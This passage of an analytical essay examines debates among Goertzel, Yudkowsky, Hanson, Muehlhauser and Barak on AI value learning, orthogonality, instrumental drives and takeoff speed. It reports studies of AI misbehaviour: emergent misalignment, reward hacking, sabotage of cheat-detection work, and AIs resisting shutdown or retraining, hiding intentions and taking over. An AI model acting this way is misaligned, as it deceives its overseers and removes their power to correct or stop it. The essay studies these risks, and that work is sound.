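This bias can matter more than the rarity of friendly minds. Suppose that only one possible mind in a billion is friendly, but the builders' methods are a billion times more likely to produce any given friendly mind than any given unfriendly one. The builders then have about a one in two chance of success. So rarity alone doesn't make failure likely, but the rarer friendly minds are, the more strongly the builders' methods must favour them.

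Goertzel's reply therefore defeats the argument about random minds, but it doesn't show that the bias is strong enough or in the right direction. Builders keep systems that do what users ask and seem pleasant, and a mind could pass those tests without caring about people. In 2010 Goertzel thought that broad real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would discourage a mind from crushing others. He added that he was no more certain of this than of its opposite.

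### How wrong can the values be?

The claim that human value is fragile is harder to dismiss, because it applies even to builders who aim at human values. Yudkowsky argued for it in January 2009 in *Value is Fragile*, an essay that he said relied on most of his earlier writing on the blog Overcoming Bias. He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

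He wasn't asking for a future full of people like himself. He would have been happy with a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, and he thought the future would look like that if things went right. If things went wrong, he expected it to be dull, and he described three minds that each lack a single human value:

- A mind without boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.
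- A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery, love and friendship, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would produce the feelings and nothing else.
- A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was not sure that such a mind was possible.

He did not think that every omission would be fatal, only that more than one of them could be.

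Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent being would not necessarily get bored. A mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, but he said that exploring is useful only up to a point. A machine that wants the best result will search for a while, settle on the best option it has found, and then repeat it. People want novelty for its own sake, which he regarded as an accident of human evolution.

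In his 2010 summary of the claim, Goertzel described an AGI that drifts away from its values, whereas Yudkowsky's imaginary minds faithfully pursue an incomplete set of values. Goertzel, who considered human value "fairly robust", replied that it has changed throughout history, already takes many forms, and will keep changing along with AGI and other technology.

Human values have changed a great deal over history and still been worth having, but all of those changes took place in brains that already had the capacity for boredom, affection and pain. A medieval monk and a modern Californian would disagree about nearly everything, yet neither would choose to relive the same afternoon for ever. People also change their values by appealing to other values. Opponents of slavery appealed to a sympathy and a sense of fairness that their listeners already had. Yudkowsky similarly argues in his essay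 that changing human morals for the better requires some standard of what is better, and that this standard exists only in human brains. History is therefore weak evidence about the values of a mind that lacks something every human society has had.

The fragility claim also depends on how strongly the AI optimizes. Suppose people have 100 units of effort to divide between pleasure and novelty, and the value of the result is the product of the two amounts, so either is worthless without the other.

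| What the AI does | Pleasure | Novelty | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both equally | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Gives pleasure nine-tenths of the weight | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Wants only pleasure, and as much as possible | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants only pleasure, but stops at 60 and leaves people the rest | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |

In this example, badly wrong weights destroy nearly two-thirds of the value to people. Leaving novelty out destroys all of it, but only if the AI pursues pleasure without limit. An AI that leaves novelty out but pursues only a modest amount of pleasure does almost no harm. If the value to people were the sum of the two amounts instead of their product, every row would come to 100 and the omission wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky's examples make it plausible that at least some human values multiply. But the examples also depend on a mind that pushes its aims to the extreme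 and controls nearly everything, which is a separate claim about AI, not human values.

By 2015 Goertzel had accepted part of the argument. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) is a long review of Bostrom's book of the same main title. Bostrom had imagined telling a superintelligence to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the instruction rules out interfering with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Goertzel agreed that short summaries of human values carry their usual meaning only within human culture, and credited Yudkowsky with arguing this elegantly. But he thought the examples refuted one simplistic kind of design, in which the builders give the AI an explicit formula to maximise. An AI that absorbed values by living with people might not have that weakness, though he granted that it could still learn the wrong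 lessons.

### Knowing what people value, and caring

Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was more confident that machines could learn human values. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he pointed out that people learn what others value by being close to them for a long time, and he expected much more intelligent machines to learn this too. He thought any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what humans value. He worried more about an AI that knew exactly what its rich and powerful owners wanted and dominated everyone else on their behalf.

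Muehlhauser agreed that such a machine could learn human values, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". Sotala made the same point about an AGI that understands its makers' wishes. Muehlhauser thought getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them would be like getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant. He asked Hibbard to imagine an all-powerful genie that will forever enforce whatever goal people give it. If they ask for the most pleasure possible, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating a single moment.

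Hibbard replied that neither a reasonable person nor an AI with an accurate model of human values would want that. He agreed that nobody could write such a model down. Linguists had spent generations writing rules for language, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, while programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real usage did better. He expected learning to work better for values too. This left the problems that people's preferences are inconsistent, change with experience and differ between people. But almost everybody ranks human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so he thought a reasonable solution should at least rule that out.

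Hibbard's comparison with language has held up well. Modern language models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and they can describe what people value in far more detail than any list of rules could. But his argument about extinction assumes that the AI's goal is to satisfy its model of human values, and Muehlhauser had asked how anybody would give it that goal.

### Clever machines with stupid goals

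Goertzel questioned whether a superintelligence could be as single-minded as that genie. For years he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, without specifying which goals. By this standard, a machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be extremely intelligent. When he and Muehlhauser argued over this example in their 2012 dialogue, Goertzel found the definition useful in his daily work but felt that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos".

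Muehlhauser did not know what this meant. He argued that the goal might be stupid by Goertzel's standards, but that didn't make the machine any worse at achieving it. He therefore avoided the word "stupid" and asked a simpler question. Would a machine with vastly superhuman abilities decide to change its utility function, the numerical score it tries to maximise, if that score was highest when every molecule had the shape of Mickey Mouse? Muehlhauser thought it would not.

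Goertzel doubted that such a machine could exist. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a great deal of computation, so any real intelligence must also rely on unconscious processes that need less computation and interact with its surroundings. These processes might gradually move it away from some goals and towards others. He suspected that an intelligent system would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal, but admitted that he had no rigorous argument. He also tried to define a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its main goals based on experience.

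*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) continued the discussion with the orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom had stated it in *The Superintelligent Will*. Goertzel said that intelligence might combine with almost any goal, "but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed an "interdependency thesis" instead, which holds that in the actual world, the probability that a system has a particular goal varies greatly with its level of intelligence. Bostrom had written that it was probably easier to build a superintelligence that valued only calculating the decimals of pi than one that valued human welfare. Goertzel complained that Bostrom gave no evidence, and guessed that the pi-calculating machine, once in contact with the real world, would end up pursuing something less idiotic.

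In 2015 Goertzel added another comparison. He said that classical thermodynamics allows a person's head to turn spontaneously into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, but that nobody spends much time worrying about it.

Pi was a poor example because, as one reader of the dialogue pointed out, people happily devote their lives to it. They look for patterns in its digits, invent faster ways to calculate it and build supercomputers to do so. An intelligent mind can therefore find pi worth its time. But these people also have families and take breaks, while Bostrom's machine would have no other goal.

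The two theses are compatible. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and the interdependency thesis is about which are probable. Similarly, a person of any income could in principle eat any diet, yet rich and poor people eat differently.

The orthogonality thesis is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind. But it does not show that an unkind one is likely, which would take evidence about the goals that real methods of building AI produce. The interdependency thesis has a similar gap. Even if highly intelligent machines avoid stupid goals, they may not aim for human survival, since a superintelligence might consider keeping eight billion people alive as pointless as the Mickey Mice.

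Goertzel tried to fill this gap in 2025 with evidence from animals. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and earthworms, and also tend to be warmer toward others. Humans are more intelligent than other mammals and tend to extend their compassion more widely. The pattern is real, but all these animals evolved. Compassion helped mammals survive because they feed their young and many of them live in groups. A machine need not have any such history. Even in humans, compassion has not prevented them from driving many other species to extinction.

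### Sub-goals that nobody asked for

An AI with a harmless-sounding goal might still be dangerous because of what it does to achieve it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals, whatever those goals were. Goertzel thought the argument relied on evolution and would hold only if many separate AIs competed for resources. He doubted this would happen, because AGIs might merge into what he called a "mindplex", a network of minds less separate than human minds are.

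Muehlhauser also thought it unlikely that many AGIs would compete with one another, but he said the argument had never depended on that. He preferred Bostrom's version, in which many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such sub-goals because these sub-goals help with a wide range of final goals.

Goertzel accepted the claim about a wide range of goals but denied that the conclusion followed, because a wide range need not be a majority and the AGIs that people build might fall outside it. In the dialogue he called the phrase "somewhat weaselly". If Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals, the conclusion would have followed more easily, but Goertzel would have rejected the premise. In his 2015 review he asked whether "wide range" meant 90 per cent of goals, 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and said that nobody knew enough to give even a rough number.

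Muehlhauser answered that these sub-goals come from planning. An intelligent system makes plans to achieve its goals rather than just following fixed rules for each situation, so if more resources would help, a good planner will try to get them. Builders could add rules against this, but he thought a superhuman AGI would realise that it could achieve its goals better by finding a way around the rules.

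A machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could calculate more with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off. Ordinary planning would therefore lead it to acquire computers and resist being switched off, even without any fear of death or love of power. Muehlhauser is right that these drives can arise without evolution or a careless programmer putting them in.

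But the inference depends on the machine's goals. If it wants only to compute a million digits and then stop, extra computers are of little use to it. If it also cares strongly about obeying its operators, it will let them switch it off. Similarly, Muehlhauser's remark about getting around the rules applies only if the rules are obstacles to what the AI wants. An AI that wants to keep a rule has no reason to get around it. So Goertzel was right that Bostrom's conclusion does not automatically apply to the AGIs that people will build. It applies if their goals are open-ended and they care too little about what their plans would damage.

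A friendly AGI would also seek resources, since it would need electricity to cure diseases. Hibbard observed that an AI with human values would gather atoms only while this made the world better by those values, and killing people for their atoms would make it much worse. Sub-goals such as gathering resources are therefore dangerous mainly in an AI whose final goals are wrong, and they make its mistakes far more serious.

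Another reader of the dialogue doubted that anyone could easily build a machine with a real-world goal. An AI gets information about the world only through its sensors, so one told to maximise paperclips might put a single paperclip into a box of mirrors and count the reflections. The reader meant this as reassurance about paperclip machines, but it is also a problem for friendly AI, because a machine that should care about human happiness might produce only the appearance of it.

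### Would an AGI keep its first goals?

Muehlhauser could not see why an AI would ever decide that its own goal was stupid and replace it. Suppose a machine has the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and considers rewriting itself so that its goal is to write poetry instead. It judges this plan by its current goal, and the plan is bad by that standard because the machine would stop working on the proof. A machine with utility function U will change its goal only if it expects a higher value of U from changing than from staying as it is, which is normally not the case.

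The reasoning is sound for a machine that judges its options by an explicit goal, can predict what a change would do, and controls whether the change happens. Goertzel doubted that a real superintelligence would be like this. He thought that calling it an "optimization power" was like a dog calling a human an "eating and mating power", which is partly accurate but leaves out most of what humans do. Muehlhauser referred him to Omohundro's work on why advanced systems tend to become optimisers, and let Goertzel have the last word.

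Goertzel said that both sides were arguing from intuition. The Institute's people felt strongly that sub-goals would converge, but could show only that they converge for a "wide range" of minds. Goertzel could defend only the claim that OpenCog might turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, though he felt strongly that it would.

In his 2015 review Goertzel also argued that AGIs that don't care about preserving themselves or their goals should win a struggle for power against AGIs that do. An AGI that can create any successor it can think of has more designs to choose from than one that insists on successors with its own identity and goals, so it can build a stronger successor. This logic is correct as far as it goes, since a restriction never adds options. But it requires competition among AGIs, which Goertzel himself thought unlikely. It also isn't reassuring, because the winners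 would care only about making more powerful machines.

Muehlhauser's argument that an AGI would protect its goals also implies that a good upbringing would last, provided the AGI had truly acquired human values. If Goertzel was right that minds outgrow their goals, an AGI might outgrow a terrible goal, but it might equally outgrow the values people had taught it.

Goertzel largely accepted this. He tended to agree with four of the six beliefs he attributed to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, including that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals would probably stop pursuing them eventually if it were free to modify itself. He partly agreed that its goals would most likely end up having little to do with human values. His main disagreement was over whether this would kill everyone. He thought sufficiently advanced AGIs might leave humans alone and go somewhere humans could not even detect. He also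 thought people could not judge the odds, just as ants cannot predict what human settlers will do to ant colonies.

Goertzel's answer to the argument about random minds was that human design and teaching would shape an AGI and its descendants. This concession seriously weakens that answer. If what they learn probably won't last, a good upbringing improves the early years but gives much less assurance about the superintelligence that follows.

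### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel responded to this problem by denying that lasting goals are what matters. He drew on the idea of "open-ended intelligence" from David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe intelligence as a process in which many interacting parts reach higher and higher levels of coordination, without any goal fixed in advance. Their examples include the evolution of life, the growth of brains, beehives and human societies.

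On this view, a goal is only a rough description of what an intelligent system is doing. A person's goals change constantly and have limited influence on what the person does. Goertzel conceded that a mathematician might find a utility function to fit anybody's behaviour, but compared this to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to make their theory fit the planets' movements. Even OpenCog, which has explicit goals, would only be guided by them and might later redefine them.

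He contrasted this with Yudkowsky's ideal AGI, which always chooses whatever best serves its original goals. A growing child becomes interested in different things, as well as getting better at obtaining what it already wanted. An AGI that kept maximising its first goals could never develop in this way, so Goertzel thought people should ask how to take part in the growth of the next kinds of intelligence instead of how to make those goals permanent. Weinbaum told him that abilities and goals evolve together and cannot seriously be separated, and that reducing intelligent agents to tools with rigid, imposed goals was what slave societies had done to humans.

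The idea of open-ended intelligence weakens the arguments about pi machines and paperclips, which assume a mind with one fixed aim, but it gives no reason to expect a better outcome. A mind can be dangerous without a fixed aim. The humans who hunted the dodo to extinction were not maximising anything. Goertzel also wrote that real development is necessarily unpredictable to any simpler systems nearby, and people would be simpler than a superintelligence. His examples of open-ended change include mammals replacing the dinosaurs. He reasonably suggested that a naturally cooperative AGI, open to feedback, would be less likely to misunderstand its first goals absurdly, but he gave no argument that it would stay cooperative once it no longer needed anyone's feedback.

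### What language models have added

By 2025 Goertzel thought language models had settled part of the dispute. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he argued that these models show intelligence and values to be intertwined in practice, if only to a limited extent. Developers can influence a model's behavior by training it, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values. He considers language models only early evidence because he does not believe they will become AGI.

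Successful training is better evidence that values can be taught than that they go together with intelligence. If developers can make the same model either kind or cruel without changing its abilities much, then its intelligence did not determine its values, which is roughly what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

An experiment from February 2025 came close to this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model extra training on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

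The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers it recommended dangerous activities, admired Nazis or proposed that AIs should enslave humans. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment", because training on one narrow task had changed the model's behaviour in many unrelated areas. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates as high as 50 per cent in some models.

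In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user said it was for a computer security class. That copy gave almost no hostile answers, so the insecure code alone was not enough to change the model. It apparently mattered whether writing the code deceived someone.

Supporters of the Institute can point to much in this result. A narrow flaw in the training produced a broad change that nobody had asked for, much as the fragility argument would suggest. The result also illustrates Muehlhauser's distinction between capability and motivation, since the model presumably retained its knowledge of what people value when it began to recommend harming them.

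Goertzel's supporters can also draw on this result, because the model behaved like a villain from human history or fiction rather than acquiring an alien goal like making paperclips. That suggests its bad values, like its good ones, came from human culture. Yudkowsky himself wrote on X that he would not have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. It suggested to him that good things were becoming tangled together inside the models, so that even writing secure code was connected with being decent. If so, training a model to be good in some ways might make it good in others, and builders would not have to specify every human value separately.

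*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a June 2025 paper by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, gives more evidence for this explanation. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of models that had gone wrong in this way, and called it a "toxic persona". The same pattern was active when models processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

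That repair was easy, which supports Goertzel's plan of correcting early systems as problems appear. But the researchers knew something was wrong, had full access to the model, and could retrain it whenever they liked, and the model couldn't stop them. The argument about goal preservation concerns a system that understands how retraining would change its goals and can resist it, so an easy repair of a weaker model doesn't refute that argument.

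Betley and colleagues had deliberately trained their model on bad examples, which a responsible developer would try to avoid. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a more natural cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for succeeding at tasks from Anthropic's real training where cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its behaviour on unrelated tests got worse. When asked to help with a project for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

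Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in place when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better, reducing misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent even though the model still cheated almost all the time. As with the computer security class, the same actions affected the model's character differently depending on what they seemed to mean.

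People can teach a machine values, as Goertzel said, but they may teach it values they never intended, and a friendly conversation may not reveal them. MacDiarmid and colleagues knew where to look because they had set up the cheating themselves. None of these models could redesign itself or was strong enough to keep its new values against its makers' wishes, so the experiments don't show whether a superintelligence would keep the values it learned from people.

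## Would early systems give enough warning to learn from?

Goertzel's plan to learn from AGI toddlers works only if they are safe to study and if the lessons still hold for much stronger systems. Goertzel himself wrote in 2010 that anyone who accepts the Scary Idea has "a big problem" with his plan, because one of the early systems might go through a hard takeoff and rewrite itself into something that destroys everybody.

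A slow rise in capability would give people years to study early systems, but those years would help little if the strongest systems behaved in ways the weaker ones never had.

### When could a takeoff start?

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible and did not claim to know the odds. But he considered it very unlikely before some AGI had "very obviously demonstrated" the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress toward that level to be fairly gradual. On this view, an AGI with a toddler's abilities is safe to study because it can't redesign itself.

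Yudkowsky described a similar threshold in his 2008 debate with Hanson, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is a nickname for an AI's sudden rise through self-improvement.) He expected the real jump to come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He thought this would happen at about the time it could handle whatever humans can, although the process might start with a more primitive system.

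But Goertzel was counting on a demonstration of broad intelligence, and the feedback loop requires only skill at AI research. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that an AI and a person with the same exam score usually perform differently on other tasks. An AI might therefore become an outstanding AI researcher while still failing at things most adults can do. The clear demonstration Goertzel was waiting for could then come after the loop had started.

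### Why Yudkowsky expected a fast rise

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If £100 earns 10 per cent a year, someone who spends the interest collects £500 over fifty years, while someone who reinvests it ends up with about £11,700. When the interest is spent, the total collected grows steadily, y = m·t. When it is reinvested, the rate of growth is proportional to the amount already there, dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(m·t).

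He expected AI to do more than this, because technology already grows roughly exponentially while the brains that produce it stay the same. In 2008 people commonly said that computing power doubled every eighteen months. In the simplest version of the argument, the researchers run on the chips they design, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes eighteen months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and the whole infinite series takes only three years.

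Yudkowsky argued that the loop of self-improvement would either stall or run away, because smooth growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. He did not claim that anything would become infinite on a certain date.

He also expected sudden jumps. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make all its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet, which gives it ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement applies to a much larger machine.

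He drew another reason from biology. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and much the same anatomy, yet only humans build computers. He took this as a slight hint that a few last changes to a mind's design can make an enormous difference. Neurons also fire about a hundred times a second, while an ordinary chip in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, so a well-designed AI might think far faster than people do.

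For these reasons he wrote that people "can't count on warning, or time to react". He gave the example of plutonium just past the critical point, where the number of neutrons can double in a tenth of a second and deliver a fatal dose before anyone can react. But his prediction was qualitative, and he admitted that he had no mathematics that could predict the course of a takeoff, because the jumps and bottlenecks were too irregular.

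Yudkowsky later cited a real example of fast learning in *AGI Ruin*. AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This shows that human ability isn't a natural stopping point. But Go is unusually easy to practise, because the rules determine who has won and a computer can play a game in moments. AI research requires experiments, many of which are slow and expensive. *AI Takeoff*, a reference article on LessWrong, lists dependence on feedback as one reason a takeoff might last years or decades.

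### Hanson's objections

Hanson began with an earlier attempt at something similar. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools to help it build better ones. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. The team then lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because better tools didn't improve his team's brains, whereas an AI would improve the intelligence it uses to improve itself.

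Hanson also found Yudkowsky's growth equations unpersuasive. In a real economy, dozens of things speed one another up, yet overall growth is usually still ordinary exponential growth. A model that includes only two of them can produce a curve that shoots up to infinity.

Suppose each eighteen-month doubling takes nine months of thinking and nine of building and testing. Researchers who thought infinitely fast would still need nine months for each doubling. Progress would be twice as fast but still exponential. A runaway requires every slow step to speed up, including those in factories.

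Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would have to grow to become very powerful, and neither had a way to measure it. Hanson guessed that going from unimportant to able to take over the world would take more than twenty orders of magnitude (powers of ten). Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's power would multiply it by about a million, which he called "nowhere near enough". Yudkowsky answered that it might take some years to push an AI to the critical point, but that from there it would need only two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, and more growth would follow. A factor of a million is six orders of magnitude, so by Yudkowsky's estimate Hanson's twenty insights would be enough to get an AI from the critical point to nanotechnology.

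Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one AI project could leave all the others behind. This depends on whether AIs improve mainly through better "architecture", the basic design, or through more "content", the knowledge they accumulate. If content matters most and developers share it, the whole industry advances together. Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered most, and that AIs with different designs could hardly share what they had learned, so each AI's improvements would stay with it.

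Language models lend some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies have built similar models from similar data and have stayed fairly close to one another, which fits Hanson's picture better. But Hanson also admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, and Yudkowsky said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed AI to learn from a huge pool of electronic data instead, as language models do.

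When Hanson pressed him about timing, Yudkowsky said his argument did not need a takeoff in a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project might keep its secret that long. So even in 2008, much depended on whether anyone outside the project could see the work, because only then would outsiders have some chance to study the system and react during those two years.

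Hanson wrote about the subject again after Goertzel's 2010 post, and he supported Goertzel's position less fully than Goertzel had suggested. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI* he was "pretty skeptical" that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, and he doubted that a provably friendly design would restrain such a machine. But he thought it quite likely that the whole world economy would suddenly start growing much faster, mostly through machine intelligence, and that competition would produce creatures whose values people dislike. In that sense he considered "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI" likely. He accepted this because human values had always changed between generations, and because he thought a world government set up to prevent it would be worse.

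Hanson's reasons for rejecting the lone machine in the basement don't guarantee that people will have time to learn. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that if many AIs traded improvements with one another, they might all still leave humans behind.

### How fast are AI systems improving?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled roughly every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Other organisations later estimated the doubling time at about four months.

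In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The series therefore shows rapid progress up to that point but is unreliable beyond it, where people would most want to know whether progress is speeding up again.

Barak used METR's results to argue that people would have time to learn. He assumed that horizons quadruple every year, which would leave sizeable gaps between an AI that matches a top hacker, one that matches a top hacking team, and one that matches a powerful state. Horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, and those that double every 89 days grow about seventeenfold. Suppose that AI becomes truly dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours). Reaching that point from 16 hours would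 take about seven doublings.

| Time for each doubling | Time from 16 hours to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Six months, as Barak assumed | 3 years 6 months |
| Four months | 2 years 4 months |
| 89 days | about 1 year 8 months |

Nobody knows whether a working year is the right threshold, and the trend may not continue. But all three results are far longer than a month and far shorter than the decades many people expected in 2010. A year or two is enough time for many experiments, though perhaps not to build a mature science from them.

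In the discussion of *The Problem*, a statement of the Institute's case, one commenter estimated that a three-year window with nearly human-level AGIs would make an AI takeover look three times less likely, reducing a risk of 60 per cent to 20 per cent. This is one person's estimate, but it shows that someone can take the danger seriously and still think that speed changes the odds.

METR's series cannot show how much of the progress comes from AI improving AI, because money, chips and human researchers increased at the same time. Anthropic has tried to measure this more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company said its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.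 The company also did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its progress.

These two findings are compatible. If an AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take 74 per cent as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, the AI would have to do half the work instantly. Claude's share of the work rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, which is fast enough to worry about, but progress hasn't yet sped up nearly as much.

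Researchers have also modelled the loop more carefully since 2008. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models had suggested. It can happen only if the "generation time", the time it takes to get from one AI to the better AI it helps to build, rapidly approaches zero. Training large models and making chips both take time, which counts against the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's argument.

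Growth can be faster than exponential even without this. Suppose each trip around the loop takes three months, but the first doubles the AI's ability and the next three multiply it by four, eight, and sixteen. After a year, its ability has risen by a factor of 1,024. This growth never reaches infinity, but it would leave very little time to study each generation before the next.

So far, the evidence fits a sudden leap in someone's basement much less well than it fits Goertzel's expectation of visible progress toward advanced AI. The Argument's reviewer likewise thought the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case was the possibility that a laboratory stumbles into superintelligence overnight. But the loop that Yudkowsky described has only begun to operate, so smooth progress until now is weak evidence of what will happen once AIs do most of the research. Goertzel expects human-level AGI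 by about 2029 or slightly earlier. In his 2025 essay, he wrote that he was especially concerned about the period between early AGI and superintelligence, when job losses could lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns. That worry makes sense only if the period lasts long enough for people to lose their jobs and react.

### Do lessons from weak systems carry over?

Yudkowsky's later argument depends much less on speed. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Soares developed this in their 2025 book by dividing AI development into Before, when no AI is strong enough to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and After, when some AI could kill everyone and so must never want to. Engineers cannot test their methods under the conditions of After until an AI is already able to kill everyone.

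The book's online material, which commenters reproduced under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to choosing a dictator. Suppose people are considering making their co-worker Bob dictator of their country, and first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his good conduct is little evidence of what he would do with an army. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls the same difficulty the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters before he gave them power over him.

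Researchers might try to get around this by reading an AI's internal states, or by building a simulation in which it believes it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that both methods rely on a theory of how the AI thinks, which nobody can fully test until an AI has real power. The AI may also change a great deal as it becomes more intelligent, or build successors that work differently. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but only when they understand very well what they are doing. They think AI researchers are nowhere near that level of understanding.

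Barak gave the best reply. He agreed that AI would not be safe by itself and that AIs deeply built into the economy could do enormous damage if they all turned malicious at once. But he objected to the single line between Before and After. He argued that there will be many Bobs. One does an intern's job, a later one manages a team, and another perhaps runs a town and then a province. For the disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly, though none does anything else perfectly. Barak expected the tendency to act secretly against instructions to grow or shrink gradually between generations, so people would see harmful failures of increasing size long before one that could kill everybody. They might still ignore these failures, but then humanity would have missed many chances, not just one.

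He added that when people faced each new AI, they would have the previous generation of AIs to help with security and research, so they would not be relying on the defences of 2025. He also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares write about the nuclear reactors and spacecraft that failed but not about the many that worked.

Yudkowsky replied that even if the move from Before to After is gradual, the lessons still have to carry over. People can observe their failures and learn from them Before, but After, as he put it, "failure kills the observer". He is right, and Barak's gradual steps don't change this, because at some point an AI will have a real opportunity to take over for the first time, however small the last step is.

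But a new situation can be like the old one in the ways that matter. Another participant in the discussion remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The argument proves that one step will be untested, but further evidence is needed to show that the step will probably fail. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also accepts that AIs will have much more power than they had in training, yet calls the book's core argument "much weaker than the authors claim".

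The main reason to think the step is especially dangerous is that an AI, unlike a machine shipped to Australia, could behave differently on purpose. One participant expected people to have some chance of studying deceptive AIs in advance, but explained how this could still go badly. Suppose AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their intentions, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. People then catch only the deceptive AIs below X, and whatever they learn has to work all the way up to Y. The AIs they catch may also be poor examples, because they are the ones that are bad at hiding.

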